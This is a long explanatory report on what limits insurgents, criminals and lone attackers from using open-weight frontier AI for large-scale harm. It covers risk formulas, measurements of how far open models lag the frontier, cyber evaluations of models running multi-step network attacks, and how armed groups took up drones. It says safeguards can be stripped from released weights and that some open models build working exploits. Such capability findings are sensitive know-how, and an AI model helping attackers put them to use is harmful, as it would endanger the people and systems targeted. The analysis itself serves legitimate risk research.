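# What limits the harm lagging actors can do with diffused frontier AI

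## The steps between having a capability and doing harm with it

Frontier models are the most capable AI models at a given time, and only a few companies can build them. Other developers soon catch up, and some release open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Diffusion is the spread of a capability from those who first had it to others. A lagging actor is a person or group that cannot build frontier AI and gets its capabilities only after they have spread. Most people are lagging actors, but the ones who matter here are insurgents, terrorists and criminals. The question is what keeps them from using a capability they can download to do large-scale harm.

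Access to a technology has been a poor guide to how much harm a group does with it. By December 2025, the conflict monitor ACLED had counted 469 non-state armed groups that had used drones in an attack at least once in the past five years, according to its report *What's driving conflict today* (2025). Some of these groups use drones far more than others. JNIM, an al-Qaeda affiliate in the Sahel, used them in more than 100 cases of violence in three years, while the Islamic State's West African branch was responsible for 16 drone incidents since 2014, according to The Guardian's *Jihadist violence in Nigeria and DRC rose sharply last year* (2026).

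Bomb-making manuals have circulated freely for decades without producing a surge in sophisticated attacks. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) attributes this to the difficulty of everything that comes after reading one. That can't be the whole explanation, because few people want to bomb anything. When hardly anyone tries to follow the manuals, the lack of attacks is only weak evidence that following them is hard.

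Absorption is what a group does to turn a capability it can obtain into one it can use regularly. JNIM has absorbed drones, while many of the 469 have probably only tried them. Uplift is how much AI improves a person's or group's performance. A bottleneck is the step that most limits how often an attack is tried, how often it succeeds or how much harm it does.

The same downloaded model can give one group a great deal of uplift and another almost none, depending on what each already has. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares a harmful outcome to a gate at some height, and an actor's money, skill, staff and materials to a partly built ladder. If AI can supply the missing rungs, the actor reaches the gate, but if the missing rung is a laboratory, even a very capable model may change nothing.

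### Four kinds of actor

State-backed insurgents have a patron that sends weapons, money and trainers. Such relationships take time to build, and Kempkey and colleagues note that Iran's network of allied forces rests on four decades of this support. A patron can refuse to provide a new capability, or it can send the capability along with people who have already used it in war. Those people bring tacit knowledge, which is skill gained through practice and from other people. Written instructions convey it poorly, and a download doesn't include it.

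Self-financed armed groups live on what they can tax, smuggle or extort. The FARC in Colombia built up its military strength and illicit income over decades of civil war. Such a group may have thousands of members and hold territory, but it has to buy, make or steal what a patron would have supplied.

Profit-seeking criminals choose victims who can pay, and they can absorb the cost of a failed attempt. Ransomware groups, which lock or steal a victim's data and demand money, are the clearest example. Drug cartels belong partly in this group and partly with the self-financed armed groups, since they trade for profit and some of them fight like armies.

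Lone attackers have no accomplices to pay, manage or distrust, but also none to supply a skill they lack. AI advice looks most novel for these attackers. A manual cannot answer follow-up questions, and a human mentor who can might be an informant. Kempkey and colleagues argue that a chatbot avoids both problems, and they point to several attacks and plots in 2025 whose planners had used AI. They also found little evidence that AI made those attacks go better than older methods would have.

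### Attempt rate, success rate, severity

Kempkey and colleagues use a standard formula from risk analysis:

expected harm = attempt rate × success rate × severity

The attempt rate is how often actors try an attack of a given type. The success rate is the probability that an attempt succeeds, and severity is the harm a successful attempt does. Twenty attempts a year, each with a 5 per cent chance of doing $10 million of damage, cause an expected $10 million of damage a year.

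AI could change any of these three quantities. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) splits the attempt rate into the number of actors and the attempts each one makes, because AI might lead new people to try and might also let existing attackers work faster. It estimates each quantity first without AI, as a baseline, and then with it. A companion study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. With the AI models of 2025, estimated risk rose in seven of the nine, and no single factor accounted for most of the increase across them.

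The study advises against using its exact numbers for decisions. Human experts covered only one of the nine scenarios, and language models standing in for experts supplied estimates at scale. One finding from the human panel is still useful. The nine experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers and how often they would try, than about the chance that a given step would work. Most research still looks at success rates because they are easier to study.

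*The developmental dynamics of terrorist organizations* (Clauset and Gleditsch, 2009) analysed nearly 400 terrorist groups active between 1968 and 2008. Larger and more experienced groups killed more people because they attacked more often, but their individual attacks were no deadlier than those of small, new groups. The paper suggests that labour limits how often a group can attack. Each attack needs people to conceive, plan and carry it out, so a group speeds up mainly by adding cells that work in parallel, and attacks attract the recruits who form the next cells.

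All of this assumes that nobody can automate the production of attacks. Clauset and Gleditsch state this assumption, and in 2009 they singled out cyberattacks as the case where the labour limit might loosen substantially. AI agents, which are AI models that use software tools to carry out tasks with many steps, are the kind of automation that would loosen it. Such agents would be much less help to a group whose attacks require people to be physically present.

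Severity is also hard to estimate, because deaths per attack roughly follow a power law. Very large attacks are rare, but far more common than a bell curve would predict, so an average taken from a short record, or one with few large attacks, tends to be too low. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method probably underestimates total risk when harm is distributed this way, and they recommend modelling extreme cases separately.

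### Success as a chain

An attack usually requires several steps, and it fails if any one of them fails. If the steps are independent, the probability that the attack succeeds is the product of each step's probability of success.

Suppose, as an invented example, that an attack has five steps: working out a plan, obtaining supplies, getting the equipment to work, avoiding discovery and carrying the attack out. If an actor's chances of succeeding at these steps are 0.3, 0.5, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, no single step looks hopeless, but the chance of completing all five is the product, 0.018, or about one success in 56 attempts.

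| Change to the invented chain | Chance of success | Multiple of the original |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.018 | 1 |
| First step rises from 0.3 to 0.9 | 0.054 | 3 |
| First step becomes certain | 0.060 | 3.3 |
| Every step improves by half | 0.137 | 7.6 |

If AI turns a poor planner into an excellent one, raising the first step's chance of success from 0.3 to 0.9, the overall chance of success triples, but the actor still fails about 95 times in 100. Improving a single step can multiply the overall chance by no more than one divided by that step's original probability, so even perfect planning would multiply it by only 3.3. Raising the probability of each of the five steps by half would multiply it by about 7.6. A tool that helps a little with every step can therefore be more dangerous than one that solves a single hard problem, and testing one skill in isolation will not show the difference.

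The political scientist John Mueller presents an extreme version of this reasoning in *Calming Our Nuclear Jitters*, published in *Issues in Science and Technology*. He lists 20 obstacles between a terrorist group and a working atomic bomb in a target city. If the group had an even chance of overcoming each one, which he considers generous, it would succeed less than once in a million tries. If its chance at each were one in three, the odds would fall to less than one in three billion.

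Mueller is surely right that a task can be very nearly impossible overall even when every step is "not impossible". The figures deserve less trust. Nobody measured the 50 per cent, and the result depends heavily on how many steps the task is divided into. Ten obstacles at even odds would give about one in a thousand. Murray and colleagues try to avoid inflating the number of steps by leaving out those that are merely helpful and those that could fail only for a reason already counted.

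### Where the multiplication misleads

The steps are rarely independent, because competent, disciplined members usually improve a group's chances at all of them. In another invented case, half of all groups have a 0.8 chance of completing each of five steps, and the other half have a 0.2 chance. The average at every step is 0.5, and multiplying the averages gives a success rate of about 3 per cent. The true rate is about 16 per cent, nearly all of it from the competent half. Averages over "terrorists" or "criminals" can therefore hide the few groups most likely to succeed.

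Attackers also choose their route. If one step is very hard, they look for a plan that avoids it, so the relevant number is the chance that at least one available route works. Gerald Brown and Tony Cox think this is enough to make the ordinary formula unsafe to use for terrorism. *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) gives the example of an attacker with two plans, A with a 30 per cent chance of success and B with a 60 per cent chance. A defender who looks only at those numbers guards against B alone. But if the attacker can find out in advance whether B would work, then four times in ten he learns that it would not and switches to A. In this example, splitting the defence between the two plans saves an expected 576,000 lives, compared with 540,000 for guarding only against B.

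*Danger Zone*, a review of the terrorism-risk literature from West Point's Combating Terrorism Center, replies to this kind of objection that attackers could exploit a defender's probabilities only if they knew them, and that the argument implies nobody should calculate anything. The first reply works against Brown and Cox's examples in which the attacker reads the defender's analysis, but not against the one with plans A and B, where the attacker only needs to research his own options. Brown and Cox also recommend calculating for a range of possible attackers, so their argument does not rule out calculation.

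A related problem is that the attempt rate and the success rate are linked. An attacker who waits for a day when the odds are good will attack less often but succeed more often. If AI makes success more likely, more people may also think an attack is worth trying. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out this second effect.

A low success rate offers less protection when an attacker can try repeatedly. A rate of 0.018 is strong protection against someone who gets one try, as a lone attacker who risks death or prison often does. But someone who loses little by failing can keep trying, and after 39 independent attempts at those odds, the chance of at least one success passes one half. A low success rate is therefore a poor guide to the threat from ransomware, where an attacker may lose almost nothing when a break-in fails. It is a better guide to the threat from a group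 that fails for the same reason every time, since trying again won't give the group a skill it lacks.

The formula is still useful, because anyone using it to predict a disaster, or to rule one out, has to say which number is supposed to change. But it cannot explain why one group manages to acquire a capability and work it into its operations when another does not.

### What an innovation demands of those who adopt it

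In *The Diffusion of Military Power*, Horowitz (2010) proposes adoption-capacity theory, which holds that once people know about a military innovation, its spread depends mostly on how much money it takes to adopt and how much adopters must change their organisations. Costly innovations that fit existing habits therefore favour the rich, while cheap but disruptive ones favour whoever can reorganise, which is often not the group that was strongest before.

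The aircraft carrier demanded a lot of both money and organisational change. Britain's navy invented it in 1918, but that navy was the world's best at using battleships and first thought of the carrier as a way to fly spotter planes for them. The American and Japanese navies turned the carrier into a floating airfield and changed naval warfare, as Horowitz (2018) recounts in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*. Most other countries never tried to follow and bought submarines and anti-ship missiles instead, according to Strategic Studies Quarterly's review of *The Diffusion of Military Power*. Nuclear weapons are enormously expensive but have low organisational barriers, while suicide bombing is cheap but organisationally demanding.

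Adopting a technology late can even be an advantage. When Britain launched the dreadnought, a battleship that outclassed every existing warship, Germany eventually gained ground because it had no large, outdated fleet to replace. A young armed group with few settled routines may similarly have less to change when it adopts AI.

Horowitz judges how disruptive an innovation is by asking whether it changes what an organisation sees as its main task, and whether it threatens the standing of the people in charge, such as fighter pilots in an air force. He judges its cost by the price of the equipment and whether the underlying technology is commercial or exclusively military. He compares AI to general-purpose technologies like electricity or the combustion engine, and expects it to spread quickly if its military uses stay close to its civilian ones. He was writing in 2018 about states and narrow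 AI systems. Still, an open-weight model is about as commercial as a technology gets, so his theory implies that money limits its adoption less and organisation matters more.

Gilli and Gilli, in *The spread of military innovations*, re-examined the case of suicide bombing and concluded that it does not support adoption-capacity theory once problems in the research design are corrected. They think an explanation must also consider what a group stands to gain tactically, especially against an enemy with better technology. This objection can fairly be applied to AI, because a group losing badly to a modern army has reason to accept a reorganisation that a more secure group would refuse.

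## How soon and how cheaply frontier AI reaches lagging actors

A group that cannot build a frontier model can still get its capabilities by waiting until training an equivalent model becomes cheap, paying for access to someone else's model, downloading one whose developer has released its parameters (or weights), or stealing one. The delay ranges from none to years, depending on the route.

Training gets cheaper quickly. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) gives the example of a program that classifies images with 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test. Training such a program cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Part of the drop came from chips, since the computing power a dollar buys doubled about every two years. Better algorithms contributed more, halving the computation needed for that accuracy every nine months.

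Language models have followed a similar course. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic said it could match GPT-3 for a tenth of the price. At that rate, GPT-4, which reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023, would cost about $10,000 to reproduce in 2031. Insurgent groups and ransomware gangs are unlikely to wait that long, and they don't need to.

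### The access effect and the performance effect

Pilz and colleagues combine chips and algorithms into one quantity, compute efficiency, which links the money a developer spends on training to the performance of the resulting model:

performance = f(investment)

As the function f rises over time, a given level of performance costs less, so more people can reach it (the access effect). A given budget also buys more performance (the performance effect).

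Suppose a dangerous capability appears in any model above a certain level of performance. The company with the largest budget reaches that level first. As training becomes more efficient, a firm with a moderate budget can reach it too, and eventually an individual can. By then the large company is well past that level, because the same efficiency gains have improved its models. So a capability can spread to everyone without the leaders losing their lead, which they may be able to use for defence.

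The frontier's lead shrinks if extra performance stops being useful. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99 per cent accuracy in the early 2000s, and more spending can't improve much on that. If some type of attack has a similar ceiling, lagging actors will eventually be about as good at it as anyone else. The outcome would then depend on whether the capability favours attackers or defenders.

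The basic model assumes that budgets stay constant, that everyone benefits equally from better chips and algorithms, and that people can use only the models they train themselves. Pilz and colleagues later relax all three assumptions. Growing budgets and trade secrets help the leaders. AI companies' investment rose thirtyfold between 2013 and 2021, and the leading developers now publish little about their methods. But being able to use models trained by others helps lagging actors far more, because it removes the cost of training.

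### Paying, stealing and downloading

A criminal can open a paid account on the day a model comes out, and prices have fallen steeply. Puri (2026), in *Small models, big threats*, notes that GPT-4 cost $120 per million output tokens (words or pieces of words) in early 2023, while the comparable GPT-4.1 later cost about a fifteenth of that. But the developer keeps the weights on its own servers, so it can monitor customers, block requests and close accounts.

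A lagging actor that stole a current frontier model could use it without any of that supervision. Pilz and colleagues name competitors, states and major terrorist groups as possible thieves. States seem by far the most likely to succeed, since stealing weights from a leading AI company is harder than most of what lagging actors attempt. A state that succeeded would have good reasons not to share the weights.

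The most important way for frontier AI to reach lagging actors is through the release of model weights. One company pays for the training, and everyone else can have the trained model. Nobody can take the weights back after their release. How soon lagging actors get a frontier capability this way depends on how far the best open-weight models are behind the frontier.

### Measuring the lag

The research organisation Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had been an average of four months behind the best models overall since January. It compared models using an index that combines many benchmarks, which are standardised tests. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, its researchers took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the best model overall was not significantly better.

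The researchers used a generous test for whether an open model had caught up. They recalculated the uncertain scores many times from resampled results, and counted the open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in only 5 per cent of the samples. When they required its central estimate to be higher, the average lag grew to six months. The average gap was 8 index points, and Epoch AI found in a separate analysis that the frontier had been rising by about 14 points a year. At that rate, 8 points is about seven months of progress, which suggests that the six-month figure is closer to the truth.

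A newer measurement found both shorter and longer lags. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, December 2026) counted the days between each major open-weight release and the first publicly available closed model (one whose developer keeps the weights private) that scored at least as high on a different index. Several leading releases since 2024 came out roughly two to six months behind. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, was 64 days behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 when its weights came out on 4 November. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind on 1 December.

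By 3 December the figure for Kimi had grown to 93 days, only because 29 days had passed. An average over every day, like Epoch AI's, includes this waiting time between releases. The lag on release day is more useful for estimating preparation time, the period between a capability first appearing at the frontier and reaching lagging actors. Only the best open-weight model counts for this purpose. Ergo's 175 days gave defenders no extra time, because the weights of a stronger Chinese model had already been public for almost a month.

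### The lag in cyber capabilities

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by Britain's AI Security Institute in July 2026, examines the lag in hacking, which an average over mathematics, science and programming may not reflect. It puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for models released between January and September 2025. The institute tested two Chinese open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro.

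In one part of the testing, the institute gave each model five attempts at each of 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking weak encryption. It graded the tasks by the experience a person would typically need: 18 suited technical people with little knowledge of security, 25 apprentices, 19 practitioners with three to ten years' experience, and 8 experts. GLM-5.2 did about as well at all four levels as the best closed models released four months before it. V4-Pro matched a model released five months before it.

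The researchers also tested whether a model could carry out a whole attack without help on a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack had 32 steps, and they estimated it would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs. GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, a model four months older, up to step 11 and then stalled. It got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not at the cyber frontier.

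AISI treats this longer lag as weaker evidence because it rests on fewer tests. Still, one would expect a longer lag when an attack takes many steps. For example, a hypothetical model with a 95 per cent chance of completing each of 32 steps would finish about one attack in five, while a model with a 90 per cent chance would finish about one in thirty. Both would do worse against a well-defended company, because the simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

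CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the American government's testing centre, also rates the model's cyber capabilities as level with those of Opus 4.6. It puts the model's overall capability level with that of GPT-5.2, which was six months older.

In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* a cyber lag of six to seven months. The best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scored 160 on a cyber version of Epoch AI's index, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). Most of the apparent increase in the lag since July comes from counting it to October. When GLM-5.3's weights came out in August, the frontier had been at that level for only about five months. Some of these scores rest on just a few tests, so a difference of a month means little.

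### Why private tests show a longer lag

Developers can train their models on questions similar to those in a public benchmark, and the answers sometimes end up in the training data by accident. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed models on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them more aggressively to public ones.

CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 fit this explanation. On a well-known public test of software repair, the model scored 75 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 81. On a private test of rewriting programs in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. Z.ai had placed the model's coding ability roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but on the private test it scored well below the older Opus 4.6.

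CAISI probably didn't exaggerate the lag in its private test by setting up the open model badly, because it checked its set-up by reproducing two of Z.ai's own published scores. Some of the contrast may come from the tasks, since repairing software and translating it are different skills.

Public benchmarks also become less useful for comparing models over time. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, argue that every benchmark belongs to a particular era and that it is a mistake to judge all models by one fixed set. Once the leading models are close to full marks, the others' scores are bound to catch up. All five models in CAISI's comparison scored at least 95 per cent on its three mathematics tests, and GLM-5.2 beat Anthropic's much stronger Mythos Preview on one of them.

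Private tests are probably a better guide than public ones to what an attacker could do, because a real target is unlikely to resemble a published exam question. When Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own staff's work, the open-weight models struggled even with well-defined tasks, according to Mantell and Stewart.

### The release of GLM-5.3

All these measurements are of capabilities that have already spread. AISI warned in its July study that the measurements could not be used to predict whether open-weight models would repeat the unusually large jump in cyber capability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview to trusted defenders because the model could build sophisticated software attacks by itself.

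Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. The company had trained the model specifically to find software flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, and judged it capable enough to justify withholding the weights for two weeks. During that time, Z.ai tested and strengthened its safety controls and gave selected security partners access in controlled environments. It acknowledged that it could not control how people modified or used the model after release. The delay was unusual for an open-weight developer, but it added only about a tenth to a lag of four or five months.

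Once the weights are public, anyone who has them can remove the model's safeguards.

Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) argue in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models with capabilities like those of Mythos Preview have now reached the public. They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai. GLM-5.3 scored somewhat lower than Mythos Preview on the cyber index, 160 to 165. The security firm Irregular also found a gap between GLM-5.3 and the leading models. In its tests, GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the firm's best result for an openly available model (AsiaOne, *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, 2026). Succeeding at least once doesn't make the model a reliable tool, but it may be enough for an attacker who can keep trying.

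### What a run costs

AISI paired open and closed models that had similar results on its narrow tasks and compared their costs using the developers' advertised prices. The cost per task covers only tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. A full run on the simulated network used 100 million tokens.

| Open-weight model | Closed model compared | Full network run, open / closed | Narrow task, open / closed |
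|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | $46 / $85 | $6.12 / $15.17 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | $1.19 / $85 | $0.28 / $12.50 |

V4-Pro cost only $1.19, but it did not get nearly as far through the network. Still, a thousand runs with GLM-5.2 would cost about $46,000, which is a lot for most lone attackers but probably not for a successful criminal group.

Harder tasks cost more. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) found in controlled experiments that GLM-5.3 could build a working attack on a recent version of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 of computing. At prices like these, cost will rarely stop a group from trying once.

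### What the download leaves out

The largest open-weight models do not run on ordinary computers. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on Nvidia data-centre chips in the cloud. A lagging actor can also rent such chips, or pay a company that already hosts the model, so the price of the hardware is not much of an obstacle. But renting makes the actor depend on a supplier again, and the supplier can refuse to serve it.

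Lagging actors remain furthest behind in the computing power needed to run thousands of AI agents at once. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that about 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. Even if attackers and defenders had the same model, a large company could run many more copies of it than a lagging attacker could. Pilz and colleagues suggest that this could keep the leaders ahead in defence even when their models are no longer much better.

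The leading developers also have unreleased models. Raschka points out that these may have reached a given score before any public model did, in which case the true lag is longer than the measured one. Defenders gain from that extra time only if a developer tells them about the capability or gives them access.

Getting the best performance from a model also takes some expertise. When CAISI left out the instructions that Z.ai recommends for mathematics problems, GLM-5.2's scores fell by 5 to 10 per cent. CAISI's British counterpart thinks its results slightly understate what open-weight models can do, because it made no special effort to optimise them. A skilled group might therefore do somewhat better than the published results, and an unskilled one could do much worse.

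### Models that fit on a desk

Many harmful uses do not require a frontier model. Puri, a researcher at RAND, collected scores for more than 5,000 open models and found that the model size needed to reach a given average score had fallen about tenfold in a year. Puri then estimated the computing power needed for campaigns of disinformation, targeted phishing, voice-cloning fraud and deepfakes. The study based the scale of each campaign on a historical case, divided the campaign into pieces of text, images and audio, and measured the computing power used to generate each piece with models of fewer than 30 billion parameters.

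One older data-centre chip or a powerful Apple desktop computer could run most of the simulated campaigns. Ten of the older chips, which together cost thousands of dollars second-hand, provided more computing power than the upper estimate for any campaign. Common commercial uses of AI, such as transcribing customers' calls, took more computing power than any of the campaigns. A limit on computing power strict enough to stop the campaigns would therefore also stop many ordinary business uses of AI.

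This shows that cheap hardware can produce the material, but not that the material would deceive enough people. Puri accepts that nobody has fully proved that models this small are good enough. There is some evidence that they are, at least for persuasion. Puri cites an experiment in which models with as few as 7 billion parameters were more politically persuasive than a human control group.

Small models also catch up with the frontier, though later than the largest open-weight ones. An August 2025 analysis listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year. If that pace has continued, a group that does not rent data-centre chips has to wait only some months longer than one that does, and can then run the model on its own hardware without depending on a supplier.

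Some specialised models take little computation to train. AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, took about a thousandth of the computation used for GPT-3, a model from the same year. Pilz and colleagues warn that similar biological tools could help develop weapons. The companies with the largest budgets may have no head start in building such tools.

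## How insurgents and cartels took up drones

Armed groups could buy cheap drones years before anyone could download a capable AI model, so drones show what lagging actors do with a capability once access is easy. A group has to buy the machines, adapt them, train pilots, organise the pilots into a unit and keep that unit working. Then it has to adjust when its enemies respond. Some groups did all of this within three or four years, while others have flown drones for longer without attacking anyone with them.

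Civilian models gave many more non-state groups access to drones. In *Off the Shelf*, Chávez and Swed (2020) found only three non-state groups with military drones, all sponsored by Iran, but 40 groups once they included models made for hobbyists and businesses. ACLED's later figure of 469 groups comes from a different dataset, so it isn't directly comparable, but the number has clearly risen.

### The Islamic State's programme

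The Islamic State, which ruled large parts of Iraq and Syria in the mid-2010s, began flying drones in 2013. No state supplied it, and at first it used the drones only to watch its enemies. *The Islamic State and Drones* (Rassler, 2018) uses court evidence, police statements and the group's own records to trace how it went from surveillance to dozens of bombings a month.

Two Bangladeshi brothers did part of the buying through technology companies they had set up in Britain, Bangladesh and Spain. Between October 2014 and August 2015 they bought drone parts and other equipment from at least nine companies in the United States and Canada. Several orders went to a Turkish town about an hour's drive from territory the group held. On one day in March 2015, one company received twelve identical orders worth more than $16,000 in total. The purchases appear to have been legal. One seller cancelled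 an order and Turkish officials stopped one shipment, but Rassler mentions few other obstacles.

Conflict Armament Research, an organisation that traces weapons, traced nine of the group's drones back to seven sellers, none of which was among the nine companies in the court evidence. The Islamic State therefore probably had more than one supply network. That would help explain why it coped so well when a drone strike killed one of the brothers in December 2015 and police in Britain and Bangladesh arrested several associates within days. The other brother carried on from Spain for almost two more years, and the bombing campaign peaked well after the first arrests.

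The group also kept records of its drone programme. The Combating Terrorism Center at West Point published 21 internal documents about the programme that were found in Mosul, including a four-page form from a brigade under the group's weapons-manufacturing committee. Pilots used the form to tick off checks before and after each flight, mark the type of mission and add comments. The two completed forms come from different provinces of Iraq, so the brigade was apparently trying to standardise the programme across provinces. Fighters were filling in these forms in 2015, and the forms already had a box for "bombing", but the group's drones did not kill anyone until October 2016.

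That year or more of preparation fits Horowitz's theory fairly well. The drones were cheap, but building an organisation that could use them every day was harder. The Islamic State had an unusual advantage because it governed cities and had captured factories, machine tools and explosives. Conflict Armament Research found that it made its other weapons to written specifications and had inspectors check the results. Rassler thinks it took a similar approach to drones.

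In the spring of 2017, during the battle for Mosul, the Islamic State carried out 60 to more than 100 drone bombings a month. General Raymond Thomas, who commanded American special operations forces, recalled a day early that year when 70 drones flew, up to 12 at once, and the Iraqi advance nearly stopped. Iraqi troops could only shoot at the drones with small arms. The United States had known the group was working on drones, but the bombings began before counter-drone equipment was widely available.

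By September, reported sightings had fallen to seven for the month. American and allied forces had been targeting the programme's engineers, pilots and suppliers, and governments had hurried to develop and field counter-drone equipment. The group had also lost Mosul in July. These events happened too close together to measure the effect of each separately, but the second round of arrests, in Spain, Bangladesh and Denmark, can't explain much of the decline because it came on 22 and 23 September, when the drones had almost disappeared. Losing territory probably mattered most, because it took away the group's workshops, launch sites and many of its trained people at about the same time.

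### Teachers in Mali

In JNIM's first recorded drone attack, in September 2023, it dropped two bombs from a quadcopter (a small drone with four rotors) on a rival militia in central Mali and hurt nobody. *African insurgents take war to the skies with off-the-shelf drones*, a Reuters investigation by Corey-Boulet, Lewis and colleagues (2026), reports that ACLED had counted 187 JNIM drone attacks by mid-November 2026. JNIM has mostly used drones to drop bombs, but analysts told Reuters that in 2026 it made more use of drones that fly into their targets and explode.

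A spokesman for the Azawad Liberation Front (FLA), a Tuareg-led separatist movement in northern Mali, told Reuters that Ukrainians taught its members to use drones in 2023, in a 30-day course outside Mali. Ukraine had a motive, since Russian fighters support Mali's government. The separatists formed a drone team called Unit 6, which first used attack drones in July 2024, about ten months after the course.

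Even with experienced teachers, the FLA took ten months to go from lessons to a first attack. Learning to fly a drone takes less time than that. Chávez and Swed quote someone with a stake in a drone manufacturer as saying that Libyan rebels who bought one of its commercial surveillance drones in 2011 needed barely a day of training. The FLA may have spent the rest of the time practising, getting equipment across the desert, or waiting for a suitable battle.

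The Ukrainian trainers later came to Mali themselves. *Ukraine is fighting Russia anywhere it can* (Kottasová, 2026), a CNN report, found about 15 Ukrainian drone specialists working with the rebels there in September 2026. One operator said he coordinated rebel operations remotely and that Ukrainians had helped take the town of Kidal in April. The FLA denies that Ukrainians took a direct part in its operations, and Ukraine's foreign ministry rejects accusations that it supports illegal armed groups in the region. All of them have reasons to misrepresent Ukraine's role, since the operator may want credit for a victory and the FLA and the ministry may want to play down Ukrainian involvement.

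allAfrica's *Who Wins From Ukraine's Drones in Mali?* (2026) doubts that 15 people can do much to raise the standard of the rebels' fighters or change the nature of the war. That seems right for the war as a whole, but less so for drones. Unit 6 doesn't need thousands of good pilots, and one competent instructor can train many people.

Reuters could not establish whether the lessons also reached JNIM, which fights alongside the FLA. Dass (2025), in *African Non-State Actors Put Drones on the Attack*, points to Colonel Hussein Ghulam, who had links to the FLA's drone operations and joined JNIM in mid-2024. JNIM's drone activity has increased since then, and Dass thinks Ghulam probably helped. But JNIM had already been using attack drones for most of a year when Ghulam joined, and a group that is getting better at using drones will tend to use them more anyway.

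The counts are uncertain. Dass counts at least 17 armed drone attacks by JNIM up to October 2025. ACLED's figure for a period only 13 months longer is eleven times as high. JNIM stepped up its attacks in 2026, but some of the difference probably comes from what each count includes.

The Islamic State has also sent trainers to its West African branch. According to a UN report, 13 of them arrived in the Lake Chad area from the Middle East in late 2024 to help the branch acquire, assemble and use drones. The branch carried out its first armed drone attack that December. But it had been using drones for surveillance since about 2020, and had probably started experimenting with armed ones in 2022 or 2023. So the trainers may have helped it move from experiments to attacks, but they didn't start the programme. Even after they arrived, the branch used armed drones far less than JNIM, with only 15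 recorded drone attacks by November 2026.

### Which groups take up drones

Individual cases like these can mislead, because groups that succeed with drones attract the most attention. Chávez and Swed addressed this in a later *Armed Forces & Society* article by studying 998 armed non-state groups between 1995 and 2019, including the many that never adopted drones. Ties to other armed groups were the strongest predictor that a group would start a drone programme. Iranian sponsorship, more intensive attacks and drug trafficking also predicted adoption.

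The result fits what happened in Mali, where skills apparently moved with people, but it doesn't prove that ties cause adoption. Capable groups attract allies, and they might have taken up drones without their allies' help. A group may also copy an ally's tactics from its videos without being taught. The data end in 2019, before the war in Ukraine had produced large numbers of experienced FPV pilots and before most of the attacks in Africa and Latin America. Ties could since have become more valuable, because there are more people to learn from, or less valuable, because drones have become easier to use.

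Some evidence suggests that groups can manage with less personal contact. ADF Magazine, which covers African security, reports that online instructions have helped armed groups in the Sahel turn commercial drones into weapons, and that porous borders and weak import controls have made the drones easy to obtain. The Institute for Security Studies' *Drones as weapons* finds that the drones a group acquires seem to depend on its outside support, the territory it controls (especially transport routes), and its members' technical knowledge. A group that lacks one of these may be able to compensate with another.

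Most groups first use drones for surveillance and filming. Dass treats this as a warning sign and expects groups such as al-Shabaab, al-Qaeda's affiliate in Somalia, to attack with drones eventually. He may be right, but this early use does little to predict when an attack will come. Al-Shabaab used drones to coordinate and film an assault on an American base in Kenya in January 2020. By October 2025 it had not carried out an armed drone attack, although it had recruited engineers, was using 3D printers to design parts, and had allies who could teach it.

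Al-Shabaab is hard to explain by ties alone. It has sent several hundred fighters to Yemen to train with al-Qaeda's branch there, which has used armed drones since 2023. Perhaps al-Shabaab can already do what it wants with truck bombs and gunmen, and so has less reason to assign scarce people to something new. That would fit Gilli and Gilli's point about what a group stands to gain.

### Mexico's cartels and Colombia's armed groups

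The Mexican army counted 5 drone attacks in 2020, 107 in 2021, 233 in 2022 and 260 in the first half of 2023, according to CSIS's *Illicit Innovation*. The Jalisco New Generation Cartel has used armed drones since at least 2020 and has a unit of drone operators with its own insignia.

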